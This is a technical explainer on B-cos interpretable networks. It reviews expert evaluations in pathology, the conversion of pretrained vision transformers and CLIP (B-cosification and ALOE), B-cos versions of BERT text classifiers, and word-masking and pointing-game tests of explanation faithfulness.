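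On TCGA, the B-cos models gained 3.9 points of F1 but lost 1.4 and 2.3 points of accuracy, so they probably did better on rare classes and worse on common ones. Tran and colleagues say that B-cos outperformed the conventional model, which is true only of F1. They suggest that a model trained from scratch has to learn both classification and alignment, while a pretrained model can mainly learn classification.

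Binary cross-entropy, the loss that the alignment argument calls for, gave worse results on the blood cells, where the B-cos models fell 6.5 and 7.8 points behind conventional ones trained with the same loss. Tran and colleagues thought that the attention maps from this loss looked easier to interpret. They also found that different layers' internal representations were more alike in B-cos models, especially with binary cross-entropy. They attributed this to alignment but did not measure the angles between weights and inputs.

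The B-cos transform did better in a Swin transformer, a design that computes attention within small windows of the image. Replacing all its linear transformations with B-cos transforms raised F1 from 89.1 to 91.5 on NCT and from 48.2 to 53.0 on the blood cells. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on NCT and fell by 0.2 on the blood cells. Tran and colleagues suggest that the windows restore some of the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks. That explanation fits the ImageNet results, where B-cos transformers also benefited from convolutional layers.

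For the expert study, the researchers drew 32 random test images from TCGA and 56 from the blood cell dataset. For each image and model, they plotted the last layer's attention and a transformer attribution map, a post-hoc explanation that combines relevance propagation with attention. They removed the model names, shuffled the plots and gave them to two experts in histology (the study of tissues) and cytology (the study of cells). The experts ranked the models by how well each model focused on features that are important for diagnosis according to the medical literature.

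They ranked the B-cos models above the conventional ones. Some of the differences were significant at the 5% level and others only at the 10% level. The B-cos models mainly highlighted cancer tissue, nuclei and other cell structures, while the conventional models often highlighted the edges of cells. In a smaller blinded study of the Swin models, one expert compared the models on 30 tissue images and also preferred the B-cos version, and the difference was significant at the 5% level.

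Only two pathologists ranked the plots. The significance tests show that their preference holds across images, but other pathologists might rank the same plots differently.

A bigger limitation is that the experts never saw a B-cos contribution map. They judged attention and a post-hoc attribution, both of which also exist for conventional transformers. The study therefore supports the claim that B-cos training changes where a transformer attends, but it does not test whether how W(x)x splits the score makes sense to a pathologist, which is the explanation B-cos is designed to provide.

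The ranking also measures plausibility, or agreement with what experts expect, rather than faithfulness. If a conventional model uses cell edges, then a map that highlights them is correct, and the problem is in the model's reasoning. A third expert similarly suggested that the conventional transformer might overfit patterns in the dataset that help its performance. To tell whether the map or the model's reasoning is poor, the researchers could blur the cell edges and measure how much the conventional model's predictions change.

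## Converting pretrained vision transformers

The B-cos vision transformers described so far were trained from scratch. That is practical on ImageNet, where training took 90 epochs on about 1.3 million labelled images. It is much harder for a foundation model, a large network that its developers train once on a huge dataset and others then reuse for many tasks. SigLIP2, Google's model for matching images with text, was trained on about 10 billion images. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) points out that training a large foundation model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, and that a B-cos version would mean paying again. The paper proposes instead to convert the trained network by replacing its layers with B-cos layers, keeping its weights and training it a little further.

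### Rewriting the network without changing its function

A conventional network is almost a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. The first steps of the recipe convert it into exactly that without changing its outputs.

The first layer of a pretrained network expects three colour channels, whereas B-cos models use six. Conventional classifiers usually normalise each channel by subtracting its mean μ over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation σ, so red becomes r′ = (r − μ)/σ. The complement 1 − r has the mean 1 − μ and the same standard deviation, so its normalised value is −r′. If the original weight for red is w, the converted layer uses w/2 for red and −w/2 for the complement:

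(w/2) r′ + (−w/2)(−r′) = w r′.

For example, with r = 0.8, μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the normalised red value is 1.2 and its complement is −1.2. A weight of 2 in the original layer gives 2.4. The converted layer replaces it with weights of 1 and −1, which give 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4. The cosine between input and weights also stays the same, because the input vector becomes √2 times longer and the weight vector √2 times shorter.

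B-cos models trained from scratch skip this normalisation, but the converted models keep it because their weights were trained on normalised inputs. A pixel of exactly the average colour is therefore zero in all six channels, so the maps can't show it contributing to any score. The six channels were meant to prevent this problem for black pixels, but after conversion it occurs for mid-grey pixels instead.

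Another difference is that B-cos units rescale their weight vectors to length one. Doing this to pretrained weights would make the network behave unpredictably, so Arya and colleagues keep the original lengths. They reason that length can't matter when a batch normalisation layer follows, since doubling a layer's outputs also doubles the spread that the normalisation divides them by. This argument covers little of a vision transformer, where normalisation usually comes before the attention layer or MLP and a residual connection adds the result to the token's vector. Longer weights there increase the layer's share of the sum. The case for transformers is therefore based on experiments, in which unnormalised weights gave consistently good results across all the models that Arya and colleagues converted. Without rescaling, the input's length no longer limits a unit's output, although poor alignment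 still reduces it.

Attention and the activation functions stay as they are, since both are already dynamic linear.

### Raising B and removing the biases

The two remaining changes do change what the network computes, so it needs further training. Arya and colleagues compared ways of making these changes on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with 90 epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| ResNet-18 version | Accuracy | Pointing game |
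|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| B-cos from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |
| Converted, B = 1 | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| Converted, B = 1.5 | 71.6% | 84.3% |
| Converted, B = 2, biases kept | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Converted, B = 2, biases removed at once | 71.5% | 87.6% |
| Converted, B = 2, biases shrunk by the strongest decay | 71.6% | 91.2% |
| Converted, B learned during training | 71.8% | 89.4% |

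The maps need both B = 2 and zero biases. With B = 1 the pointing score stays low, and with B = 2 it reaches only 47.2% while the biases remain. How the changes are made matters much less. Raising B gradually over the whole run slightly reduced accuracy (70.2%). Shrinking the biases slowly gave the best localisation, but it requires choosing how strongly to push them towards zero, and any bias that remains breaks completeness. Arya and colleagues used the simplest option for all later models, setting B to 2 and the biases to zero immediately, then fine-tuning on the original task.

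These settings were also used for transformers, where only the size of the network and whether it had a convolutional stem made a visible difference.

### Accuracy and training time

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the eight vision transformers. The last column shows the epoch at which each converted model matched the B-cos model trained from scratch for 90 epochs.

| Model | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Epoch of match |
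|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 10 |
| Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 10 |
| Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 57 |
| Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 66 |
| Tiny with stem | 72.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% | 10 |
| Small with stem | 75.7% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 32 |
| Base with stem | 76.8% | 77.1% | 76.7% | never |
| Large with stem | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | never |

The converted transformers stayed within 1.0 point of the originals and were 0.2 points worse on average. They improved most over B-cos models trained from scratch where those models were weakest. The converted Tiny model without a stem scored 9.3 points higher than its counterpart trained from scratch, while the two largest models with a stem scored 0.4 and 0.7 points lower than theirs.

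The saving in training time follows the same pattern. Arya and colleagues report an average speedup of 5.2 times across all architectures, but this leaves out the two transformers that never caught up. Among the other six, the speedup ranged from 1.4 times for the Large model without a stem to 9 times for three of the smaller models. The calculation also excludes the time spent training the original network, which is fair when the weights are free to download.

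The convolutional networks did somewhat better. Converted versions of ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and an older ResNet-50 were 0.4 to 1.9 points more accurate than the originals. A newer ResNet-50, which was trained for longer with stronger augmentation, fell from 80.9% to 77.3%. It was still more accurate than the converted older one (76.5%), and it matched the B-cos model trained from scratch after 10 epochs instead of 46, so better starting weights help even when conversion loses some of their advantage.

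On the grid pointing game, the converted models scored 33 to 71 points higher than the originals and about as well as B-cos models trained from scratch. This range covers both transformers, tested on grids of four images, and convolutional networks, tested on grids of nine. The maps for the originals were W(x)x without the constant b(x), which is a weak explanation of a network with biases. Arya and colleagues also found that the maps from two converted convolutional networks scored much higher than post-hoc explanations of the originals, including Grad-CAM.

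### The converted CLIP model

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It can classify images without training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. It does this by comparing the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a toucan" and picking the closest.

Arya and colleagues converted a CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network rather than a transformer. They used much less data and computation than CLIP's original training. The converted model stayed competitive with the original in zero-shot classification on various datasets, and its explanation maps were much more detailed than Grad-CAM's. It also did better than an alternative that needs less computation, which is to learn one linear transformation from the features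 of a B-cos classifier trained on labels to CLIP's features.

The recipe worked less well on a transformer of this kind. Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026) applied it to the base version of SigLIP2 in *Align Once to Explain*, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.1% to 61.0%. Their own method, ALOE, reached 77.2%.

### ALOE: copying features instead of learning labels

ALOE trains the converted network (the student) to reproduce the internal features of the original (the teacher). The teacher's weights stay frozen, and the images need no labels. After this single stage, the student can replace the teacher in many tasks, with at most a small new output layer for each.

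The student starts as a B-cosified copy of the teacher with B = 2, six colour channels, no biases and unnormalised weights. According to a talk by Maser and colleagues, the conversion also uses a convolutional stem in place of the linear layer that turns patches into tokens. This probably improves the explanations, since adding a stem to B-cos transformers trained from scratch raised their pointing scores by more than 10 points.

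The student also keeps the teacher's special tokens. Many vision transformers have a [CLS] token like BERT's, and Meta's DINOv3 adds register tokens, which give the network extra working space. Each special token starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image. Like added position vectors, these tokens make the pixel map incomplete, although Maser and colleagues call the map an exact decomposition of the computation.

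The training loss has three parts:

L = L_global + L_layers + L_reg.

L_global compares the two networks' representations of the whole image. If E_S and E_T are the student's and the teacher's vectors, it is the average over images of

1 − cos(E_S, E_T),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. L_layers applies the same formula to each token's vector at three depths: one third of the way through the network, two thirds, and the end. It averages over the tokens and adds up the three depths. L_reg penalises differences in the overall size of the weights. For each layer that the two networks share, it takes the root of the sum of the squared weights in each network, subtracts one from the other and squares the result. A fixed factor sets the strength of this penalty. It keeps the student's weights from growing without limit and pushes it to learn by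 turning them, which partly makes up for dropping the unit-length rule.

Matching tokens from the middle of the network improved accuracy the most. In tests on SigLIP2, average accuracy over ten datasets was 75.5% with L_global alone and 77.9% after adding the last layer's tokens. Adding the tokens at two thirds of the depth raised it to 85.2%. The third depth added only 0.2 points, and matching every layer was slightly worse. Replacing the cosine with any of three other formulas for comparing vectors changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.5 points.

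### The basis of the data-efficiency claim

Maser and colleagues describe ALOE as 100 to 1,000 times more data-efficient than training from scratch. They trained their main models on YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million web images. They compare this with the 10 billion images used to train SigLIP2, 667 times as many, and 1.28 billion for DINOv3, 85 times as many. However, DINOv3's dataset, LVD-1689M, is named for its 1,689 million images, which would make the second ratio 113. Maser and colleagues also report good results with only 3 million images, over 3,000 times fewer than SigLIP2's.

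The claim therefore compares the alignment stage with the teacher's original training. The comparison doesn't include a B-cos model trained from scratch on billions of images, and ALOE needs a teacher that has already been trained on them. Given such a teacher, alignment needs little data. A student of SigLIP2 reached 82.8% on ImageNet after alignment on 15,000 images and 83.8% after 15 million, while the teacher scored 84.2%. The ImageNet labels are used only after alignment, to train the output layer.

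### ALOE's accuracy by task

The next table covers base-size models from three sources: a classifier trained on labels, SigLIP2, and DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained on frozen features. The k-NN test requires no training and classifies an image by its 20 nearest neighbours among labelled examples.

| Test | Source model | Original | B-cosification | ALOE |
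|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | Supervised | 81.2% | 77.7% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet, linear probe | SigLIP2 | 84.2% | 75.1% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet, linear probe | DINOv3 | 84.4% | 73.6% | 84.0% |
| Ten datasets, linear probe | Supervised | 79.6% | 74.6% | 80.4% |
| Ten datasets, linear probe | SigLIP2 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| Ten datasets, linear probe | DINOv3 | 90.2% | 70.7% | 90.0% |
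| Ten datasets, k-NN | DINOv3 | 83.0% | 50.8% | 82.6% |
| Relative depth within a factor of 1.25 | DINOv3 | 96.7% | 83.1% | 94.2% |
| Matching points between two views, within 1 cm | DINOv3 | 38.1% | 15.8% | 32.4% |

ALOE loses almost no accuracy when recognising what an image shows. For DINOv3, the drop in ImageNet accuracy shrinks with model size, from 0.9 points for the Small model to 0.3 for the Large one. ALOE loses more on tasks that depend on exact positions, as in the last two rows of the table.

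One reason for the loss is that the first ALOE models trained only on images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the position tests use larger ones. The Hugging Face page for a newer version, *ALOEv2 (multi-resolution DINOv3)*, describes another 30,000 training steps at three image sizes, which brought the models close to the teacher on these tests. ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same, at 83.9% for the base model. The update also fixed a mistake in the first models, which had matched the second-to-last block of the network instead of the last.

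*Align Once to Explain* gives two figures for its supervised model's lead over B-cosification on ImageNet. The lead is 9.2 points in the abstract but 3.5 in the appendix, which is the source of the ImageNet figures above. The two tables give different accuracies for B-cosification (71.8% and 77.7%). The appendix is probably right, because its average for B-cosification over ten datasets also appears on the models' Hugging Face download page, *ALOE*.

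The DINOv3 comparison also puts B-cosification at a less obvious disadvantage. The 2024 recipe had no version for models trained without labels, so Maser and colleagues fine-tuned the converted DINOv3 on ImageNet's labels. Training on 1,000 classes can erase features that other tasks need. On a dataset of car models, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 50.9%, while ALOE kept it at 94.5%. Fine-tuning the conventional DINOv3 in the same way would show how much of this loss comes from the labels and how much from the B-cos layers.

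Another version of the abstract of *Align Once to Explain* reports a lead of 6.6 points over a base-size B-cos transformer trained from scratch. Most of this lead comes from a more accurate starting model. ALOE's supervised teacher scored 81.2%, compared with 75.3% for the conventional base model in the 2024 study.

### ALOE's explanation scores

On grids of four images, ALOE's own maps scored well above AttnLRP, the best explanation of the teacher. AttnLRP adapts relevance propagation to attention.

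| Source model | Teacher with AttnLRP | ALOE | ALOEv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Base | 55.8% | 82.5% | – |
| SigLIP2, Base | 54.4% | 81.0% | – |
| SigLIP2, Large | 48.0% | 78.2% | – |
| DINOv3, Small | 52.9% | 79.6% | 75.8% |
| DINOv3, Base | 62.0% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| DINOv3, Large | 64.7% | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Maser and colleagues describe ALOE's localisation as competitive with B-cosification's, so its advantage over the older method is accuracy and reuse rather than better maps.

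A deletion test removed square blocks of pixels, starting with those the map ranked highest. ALOE's confidence dropped faster than the teacher's under AttnLRP or integrated gradients. For SigLIP2, however, LIME gave the best result. LIME is a post-hoc method that fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images. As with the earlier deletion tests, curves from different networks are hard to compare.

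Forty-one online workers also each compared 50 pairs of maps for DINOv3, choosing the map in each pair that better helped them understand the prediction. In a statistical model fitted to their answers, ALOE's map has a 64% chance of being preferred over integrated gradients, 70% over AttnLRP and 85% over LIME, which ranked last here despite ranking first in a deletion test.

With SigLIP2's text encoder left unchanged, the student's maps can also show which pixels match a phrase. In a preliminary experiment, Maser and colleagues connected the student to a conventional language model that describes images, and traced single words of the description back to the image. Some of the maps did not fit the words. Tracing a word through the language model requires AttnLRP, so B-cos maps are used only for the last step, from image features to pixels.

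### Cost and labels compared

| | B-cosification | ALOE |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the conversion | Yes, for classifiers | No |
| What the network learns to match | The correct class | The original's features |
| Training reported | Up to 90 epochs on ImageNet | About 40 epochs on 3 million images, or more data |
| Reuse for other tasks | Weak in the tests above | Close to the original |

ALOE saves compute when several tasks share the converted network, but not clearly for a single conversion. The older recipe's 90 epochs on ImageNet process about 115 million images, while ALOE's 40 epochs on 3 million images process 120 million, each of which must also pass through the teacher. For one classifier with plenty of labels, the older recipe is simpler, and it lost almost no accuracy on the eight ImageNet transformers.

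### Does the converted model explain the original?

In the poster *ALOE*, Maser and colleagues describe the goal as using existing foundation models to train "interpretable equivalents". The degree of equivalence matters to anyone who wants to use the converted network to understand the original. The contribution map describes the converted network's computation, so using it to explain the original makes the converted network a surrogate model, which *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) defines as an interpretable model that gives an approximate explanation of a more complex one.

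Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two networks agree. The base DINOv3 and its ALOE student classify 84.4% and 84.0% of ImageNet images correctly, but if they made their mistakes on different images, they would disagree on 32% of images. Comparing features gives stronger evidence. In ALOEv2, the cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's features is 0.98 to 0.99 at the blocks where training matched them. It falls to between 0.78 and 0.86 at the final output, which follows a normalisation layer that the loss did not include.

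A student that matches its teacher on every training image may still rely on different features of the image. Suppose every training photograph of a horse has a watermark, and no other training photograph does. Let x₁ be 1 when the watermark is present and x₂ be 1 when a horse is. If the teacher computes the feature 2x₁ and the student computes 2x₂, the two agree on every training image and the loss is zero. The student's map highlights the horse, although the teacher relies on the watermark. Their outputs differ only on images that have one without the other. For a horse without a watermark, the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs 2.

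ALOE makes such a complete swap unlikely, because the student starts from the teacher's weights and has to match every token at three depths on millions of varied images. But the conversion adds alignment pressure, which is meant to change what the weights respond to, and some evidence suggests it does. When Maser and colleagues applied four post-hoc methods to both networks, three scored much higher on the student in the pointing game, by up to about 30 points. The student may rely more on the objects themselves, or it may use the same evidence in a way that these methods trace more cleanly. Either way, a map of the student can look better than an accurate map of the teacher would.

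Even if the two networks computed exactly the same function, their maps could differ, as the two exact splits of x₁x₂ did earlier.

One could test the student as a surrogate for the teacher by removing the regions that the student's map ranks highest and measuring how far the teacher's confidence drops. This drop could then be compared with the drop from removing the regions ranked highest by the teacher's own post-hoc explanations. The published deletion test measures only the student's confidence. Until someone runs the test on the teacher, it is safer to deploy the converted network in place of the original than to use it to explain the original, because the map then describes the network that makes the decisions.

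## Turning BERT-type models into B-cos text classifiers

Developers usually build a text classifier from a pretrained encoder such as BERT, which learned general language patterns by filling in hidden words. They add a small output network, called the prediction head, and fine-tune the whole model on labelled examples. The vision recipe of Arya and colleagues converts a network that has already been trained on its task, so using it here would add a third stage after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues instead convert the pretrained encoder directly, so a single round of fine-tuning has to both teach the model the task and repair the damage done by the conversion.

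The conversion to B-cos classifiers was tested on three encoders from 2018 and 2019. The base version of BERT has 12 transformer blocks. DistilBERT is a smaller model with six blocks, trained to imitate BERT. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text.

### The recipe

The conversion takes four steps:

1. Load the pretrained encoder and delete all its biases.
2. Replace every linear layer in the blocks with a B-cos layer that starts from the same weights.
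3. Add a prediction head without the usual tanh, for the reasons given earlier.
4. Fine-tune the whole model on labelled texts for five epochs, with binary cross-entropy as the loss.

The text input needs no equivalent of the six colour channels, because an ordinary word's embedding has both positive and negative entries, so every word can contribute to the score.

| | Vision recipe, Arya and colleagues | Text recipe, Wang and colleagues |
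|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Already able to do the task | Pretrained on general text only |
| B | 2 | 1.25 for film reviews, 1.5 for news and hate speech |
| Length of weight vectors | Kept from the original | Set to one, by the paper's definition |
| Purpose of the training | Recover the task | Learn the task and adapt to B-cos layers |
| Training reported | Up to 90 epochs on ImageNet | 5 epochs on the task's own dataset |

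On one Nvidia H100 GPU, an epoch for B-cos BERT took about 5 minutes on the hate speech data, 10 on the film reviews and 40 on the news articles. A full conversion therefore takes between 25 minutes and a little over three hours. Wang and colleagues used the same learning rates (2 × 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁵) and batch size (16 texts) for the conventional and B-cos models. This makes the comparison simple, but settings that suit conventional BERT may not be the best for a network that also has to adapt to changes in its architecture.

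### What the conversion does to a pretrained unit

A small example shows why the model needs retraining and why text models use a lower B. Suppose a unit in BERT has a weight vector of length 1.2 and a bias of 0.3, and receives an input of length 10 whose cosine with the weight vector is 0.1. Its output is 1.2 × 10 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.5. Removing the bias reduces the output to 1.2, and scaling the weight vector to length one reduces it further to 1.0. The table shows how the cosine factor then changes the output of this unit and of a second one whose cosine is 0.4.

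| B | Output at cosine 0.1 | Output at cosine 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 3.18 | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 2.53 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 16 |

Small cosines are common in a model of this size, since two random vectors with 768 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. At B = 2, most of a layer's outputs could therefore nearly vanish. BERT adds each layer's output to its input before normalising the sum, so when the output shrinks, the token's old vector dominates. The layer then has little effect until fine-tuning aligns its weights more closely with its inputs. At B = 1.25, the outputs shrink much less.

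Lower values of B also worked better. On the hate speech data, B-cos BERT was 79.2% accurate at B = 1.25 and 77.5% at B = 2.

### Accuracy on three datasets

AG News contains short news items in four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. IMDB contains film reviews that are either positive or negative. HateXplain contains social media posts to be classified as toxic or non-toxic. The median text length is about 50 tokens for AG News, 256 for IMDB and 25 for HateXplain.

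B-cos BERT lost about one point of accuracy on AG News. On IMDB, accuracy fell further, from 94.06% to 91.00%, which means the model misclassified about 50% more reviews. Wang and colleagues still describe its performance on IMDB as strong.

The drop in accuracy on IMDB depends on B. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, all the classifiers used B = 1.5, and accuracy on IMDB was 89.85%. The September revision lowered B to 1.25 for this dataset, which raised accuracy by 1.15 points and hardly changed the scores of the contribution maps.

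Wang and colleagues put the loss on HateXplain at about 1%, but their tables list 80.77% for conventional BERT and 78.64% for B-cos BERT. That is a loss of 2.13 points, or 41 of the 1,924 posts in the test set. The smaller figure fits a chart in the February version, which shows 80.54% and 79.41%. The comparison of different values of B gives a third result for B-cos BERT, 78.10%. Each result is an average over three runs, and those for B-cos BERT with the same B differ by up to 1.3 points. The loss on HateXplain is small, but the data don't show whether it is nearer to one point or two.

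The February charts also cover the other two encoders. This table gives the accuracy each model lost at B = 1.5, in percentage points.

| Encoder | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.95 | 4.21 | 1.13 |
| DistilBERT | 0.60 | 3.08 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 0.90 | 4.83 | 1.22 |

DistilBERT lost the least accuracy on every dataset, perhaps because the changes accumulate over half as many blocks. RoBERTa was the most accurate conventional model on IMDB and lost the most there. The accuracies of the three conventional models on IMDB spanned 2.1 points, while those of their B-cos versions spanned only 0.8, so conversion removed much of the advantage of a better encoder.

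Accuracy drops most on IMDB, perhaps because its reviews are long. A news item about football usually contains several words that identify its topic, but a film review may praise the actors at length before criticizing the film. The model then has to combine many pieces of evidence, and a B-cos layer suppresses inputs that match its weights only weakly. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Comparing the drop in accuracy on short and long reviews would be an easy test.

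Other ways of making BERT easier to explain also reduce accuracy. Saloss, which keeps the conventional layers but adds a training penalty meant to make explanations more faithful, was less accurate than B-cos BERT on AG News and HateXplain. RGFS-SA, which selects the relevant words and then classifies the text from them, reached 80.09% on HateXplain, only 0.68 points below conventional BERT, but it was also trained on human annotations of the words that justified each label.

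Groß and colleagues call B-cos networks competitive in natural language. That is fair for AG News and reasonable for HateXplain. On IMDB, it is true only for users who would accept 50% more errors in exchange for the contribution maps.

The alignment pressure does not seem to explain B-cos BERT's lower accuracy on HateXplain. Wang and colleagues undid the changes to the model one at a time. Accuracy was 78.07% with B = 1, slightly lower than with B = 1.5. It was 79.00% with the ordinary softmax loss, and 77.65% with the biases and the head's activation function restored. All three results are well below conventional BERT's 80.77%. Either several changes each reduce accuracy a little, or the cause is something all the versions share, such as too little training after the conversion.

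### Faster convergence to a lower peak

To find the best order of training, Wang and colleagues compared several routes to an IMDB classifier. The September revision gives these results:

| Route | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Conventional fine-tuning | 94.06% |
| 20 epochs of B-cos pretraining, then the task | 92.87% |
| One-step conversion | 91.00% |
| B-cos BERT from random weights | 88.25% |

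The one-step conversion reached its best validation score after an average of 4,330 training steps, versus 6,670 for conventional fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues present this as faster convergence. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, so at 16 reviews per step, the B-cos model peaked after 2.8 passes through the data and the conventional model after 4.3.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the B-cos model peaked sooner but at an accuracy three points lower. Someone who wants a classifier with 91% accuracy needs to know how many steps conventional BERT takes to reach 91%, which could be well below 4,330. Both models also trained for the full five epochs, or about 7,800 steps, so a developer would save time only by stopping early, without knowing whether the score would have risen again.

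The step counts are also rough. They look like averages of three runs in which the researchers checked the score every 1,000 steps, since 4,330 and 6,670 are about one third of 13,000 and 20,000. If so, the difference between them is seven checks in total across three pairs of runs. The February version listed 7,330 steps for conventional BERT with the same accuracy, which also suggests that the step at which the score peaks is not stable.

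### Learning the task first

Arya and colleagues' order can be copied in text by fine-tuning a conventional BERT on the reviews, converting it, and then fine-tuning it again. The February version reports results for different splits of the epochs between the two rounds of fine-tuning. It used B = 1.5, so its figures are comparable only with each other. In that version, the one-step conversion reached 89.85% in 3,670 steps.

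| Epochs in each stage | Task first: accuracy | Task first: steps | B-cos pretraining first: accuracy | B-cos pretraining first: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 4 | 90.14% | 5,330 | 89.78% | 6,670 |
| 2 + 3 | 90.33% | 6,330 | 89.81% | 7,000 |
| 3 + 2 | 90.07% | 7,000 | 89.38% | 7,000 |
| 4 + 1 | 88.19% | 6,000 | 87.42% | 7,000 |
| 5 + 5 | 90.33% | 10,000 | 90.38% | 10,000 |

Training on the task before conversion improved accuracy by at most half a point over the one-step conversion and took 45% to 170% more steps. Accuracy fell to 88.19% when only one epoch was left after conversion, so a converted model needs at least two epochs to recover.

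The model in the last row started as a conventional BERT fine-tuned for five full epochs, which classifies about 94% of reviews correctly. After conversion and five more epochs, its accuracy was 90.33%, almost the same as that of a model that wasn't fine-tuned on the task before conversion. Conversion seems to erase most of the benefit of the earlier fine-tuning, so the one-step recipe's loss of accuracy isn't due to learning the task and adapting to the conversion at the same time.

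Converted vision transformers, by contrast, lost almost no accuracy, even at B = 2, but they were trained for up to 90 epochs on 1.3 million images after conversion. The IMDB classifier was trained for five epochs on 25,000 reviews, which is roughly a thousandth as many examples. The gap on IMDB may therefore be due more to the small amount of training after conversion than to any limit of B-cos layers in text.

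### Pretraining the converted model

If the conversion damages BERT's general knowledge of language, training on unlabelled text should help repair it. Wang and colleagues tested this by converting BERT and training it again on its original task before fine-tuning it on reviews. They hid 15% of the tokens in 25,000 Wikipedia sentences and trained the model to fill them in, with B = 1.25 in the September revision. The output layer for this task shares its weights with the embedding table, so they left it as an ordinary linear layer.

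When five epochs were split between this pretraining and training on the task, accuracy was no better than with the one-step conversion, and the contribution maps scored lower on the sequence pointing game (66 to 68, compared with 70.4). Longer pretraining improved both. In the February version, accuracy was 90.38% after 5 epochs of pretraining, 91.08% after 10 and 91.75% after 20, and the maps scored 76.7 after 20 epochs. In the September revision, 20 epochs gave an accuracy of 92.87%, which closes about 60% of the gap between the one-step conversion and conventional BERT.

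These results support the idea that the remaining accuracy loss comes mostly from damaged language knowledge. Training on the sentences recovered more accuracy than any amount of earlier training on the task itself, even though they contain no film reviews or labels. They also contain far fewer words than the roughly 3.3 billion used in BERT's original pretraining. Since accuracy was still rising at 20 epochs, more text might close the rest of the gap.

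The extra pretraining takes about 31,000 steps, several times as many as the fine-tuning. That is a lot of computation for 1.87 points if it is used for only one classifier. But the pretraining does not depend on the task, so a developer could do it once and fine-tune the result for many classifiers. With ten classifiers, it would average about 3,100 steps each. A drawback is that all ten would start from weights adapted to the same B, although Wang and colleagues chose different values for different datasets. They recommend the one-step conversion as the default, with extra pretraining for those who have enough computing resources.

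### Starting from random weights

The B-cos BERT trained from random weights reached 88.25% on IMDB, 2.75 points less than the one-step conversion that started from pretrained weights. The pretrained weights also improve the explanations. In the February version, the maps of the model trained from random weights scored 60.9 on the sequence pointing game, almost 10 points less than the converted model's.

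A model that learned English only from 25,000 film reviews comes surprisingly close. This is probably because words such as "superb" and "dull" reveal many of the verdicts in this dataset. Pretraining would probably help more on a task that depends more on grammar or knowledge of the world. Measuring how much of the benefit of pretraining survives the conversion would also require the accuracy of a conventional BERT trained from random weights on the same reviews.

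The 2026 B-cos studies described here covered image models and graphs instead of text encoders. ALOE's feature matching suggests another way to repair a converted BERT, which is to train it on unlabelled text to match the original BERT's features. This would give the converted model a target for every token in a sentence, whereas predicting hidden words gives it a target for only 15% of tokens.

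## Testing token contribution maps in text classifiers

B-cos BERT is less accurate than conventional BERT, so the case for using it depends on its contribution maps. Nobody has a correct list of the words a network used, so no one can directly check whether a map is faithful. Wang and colleagues used three indirect tests: they masked words and measured how the prediction changed (comprehensiveness and sufficiency), joined passages of different classes (the sequence pointing game, or SeqPG), and asked people to rate the maps.

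### Masking words

DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes them as widely adopted. Suppose a model gives "superb acting but slow plot" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the map ranks "superb" first and "acting" second.

| Top-ranked words | Probability with these words masked | Drop | Probability with only these words kept | Drop |
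|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| superb, acting | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.93 | −0.03 |

Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the model's confidence after masking the top words, here 0.55. Sufficiency is the average drop after keeping only those words, here 0.01. On the 100-point scale Wang and colleagues use, these are 55 and 1. High comprehensiveness means the model needed the words the map ranked highest. Low sufficiency means those words were almost enough for the prediction, and a negative value means the model became more confident without the rest.

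Wang and colleagues masked the top 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the nine drops. To score well, a map therefore has to rank tokens accurately across the whole text, not just find the one or two most important words. They used 2,000 texts each from AG News and IMDB, and all 1,924 test posts from HateXplain.

Other researchers use the same names for different calculations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the predicted class changes. If masking lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55 in a task with two classes, this method records no change, while Wang and colleagues would record a drop of 35 points. Its sufficiency score counts how often the prediction stays the same, so higher is better, whereas lower is better in Wang and colleagues' version. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only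 if their definitions match.

### Joining passages

SeqPG avoids masking. In an AG News example, the researchers join a sports item and a science item and compute one map for each class. If the "sports" map has positive contributions of 3 in the sports item and 1 in the science item, 75% of the positive contribution is in the correct item. If the "science" map has 2 in each item, its share is 50%, and the SeqPG score for the pair is the average, 62.5%. Attention gives the same map for both classes, so it always scores 50%.

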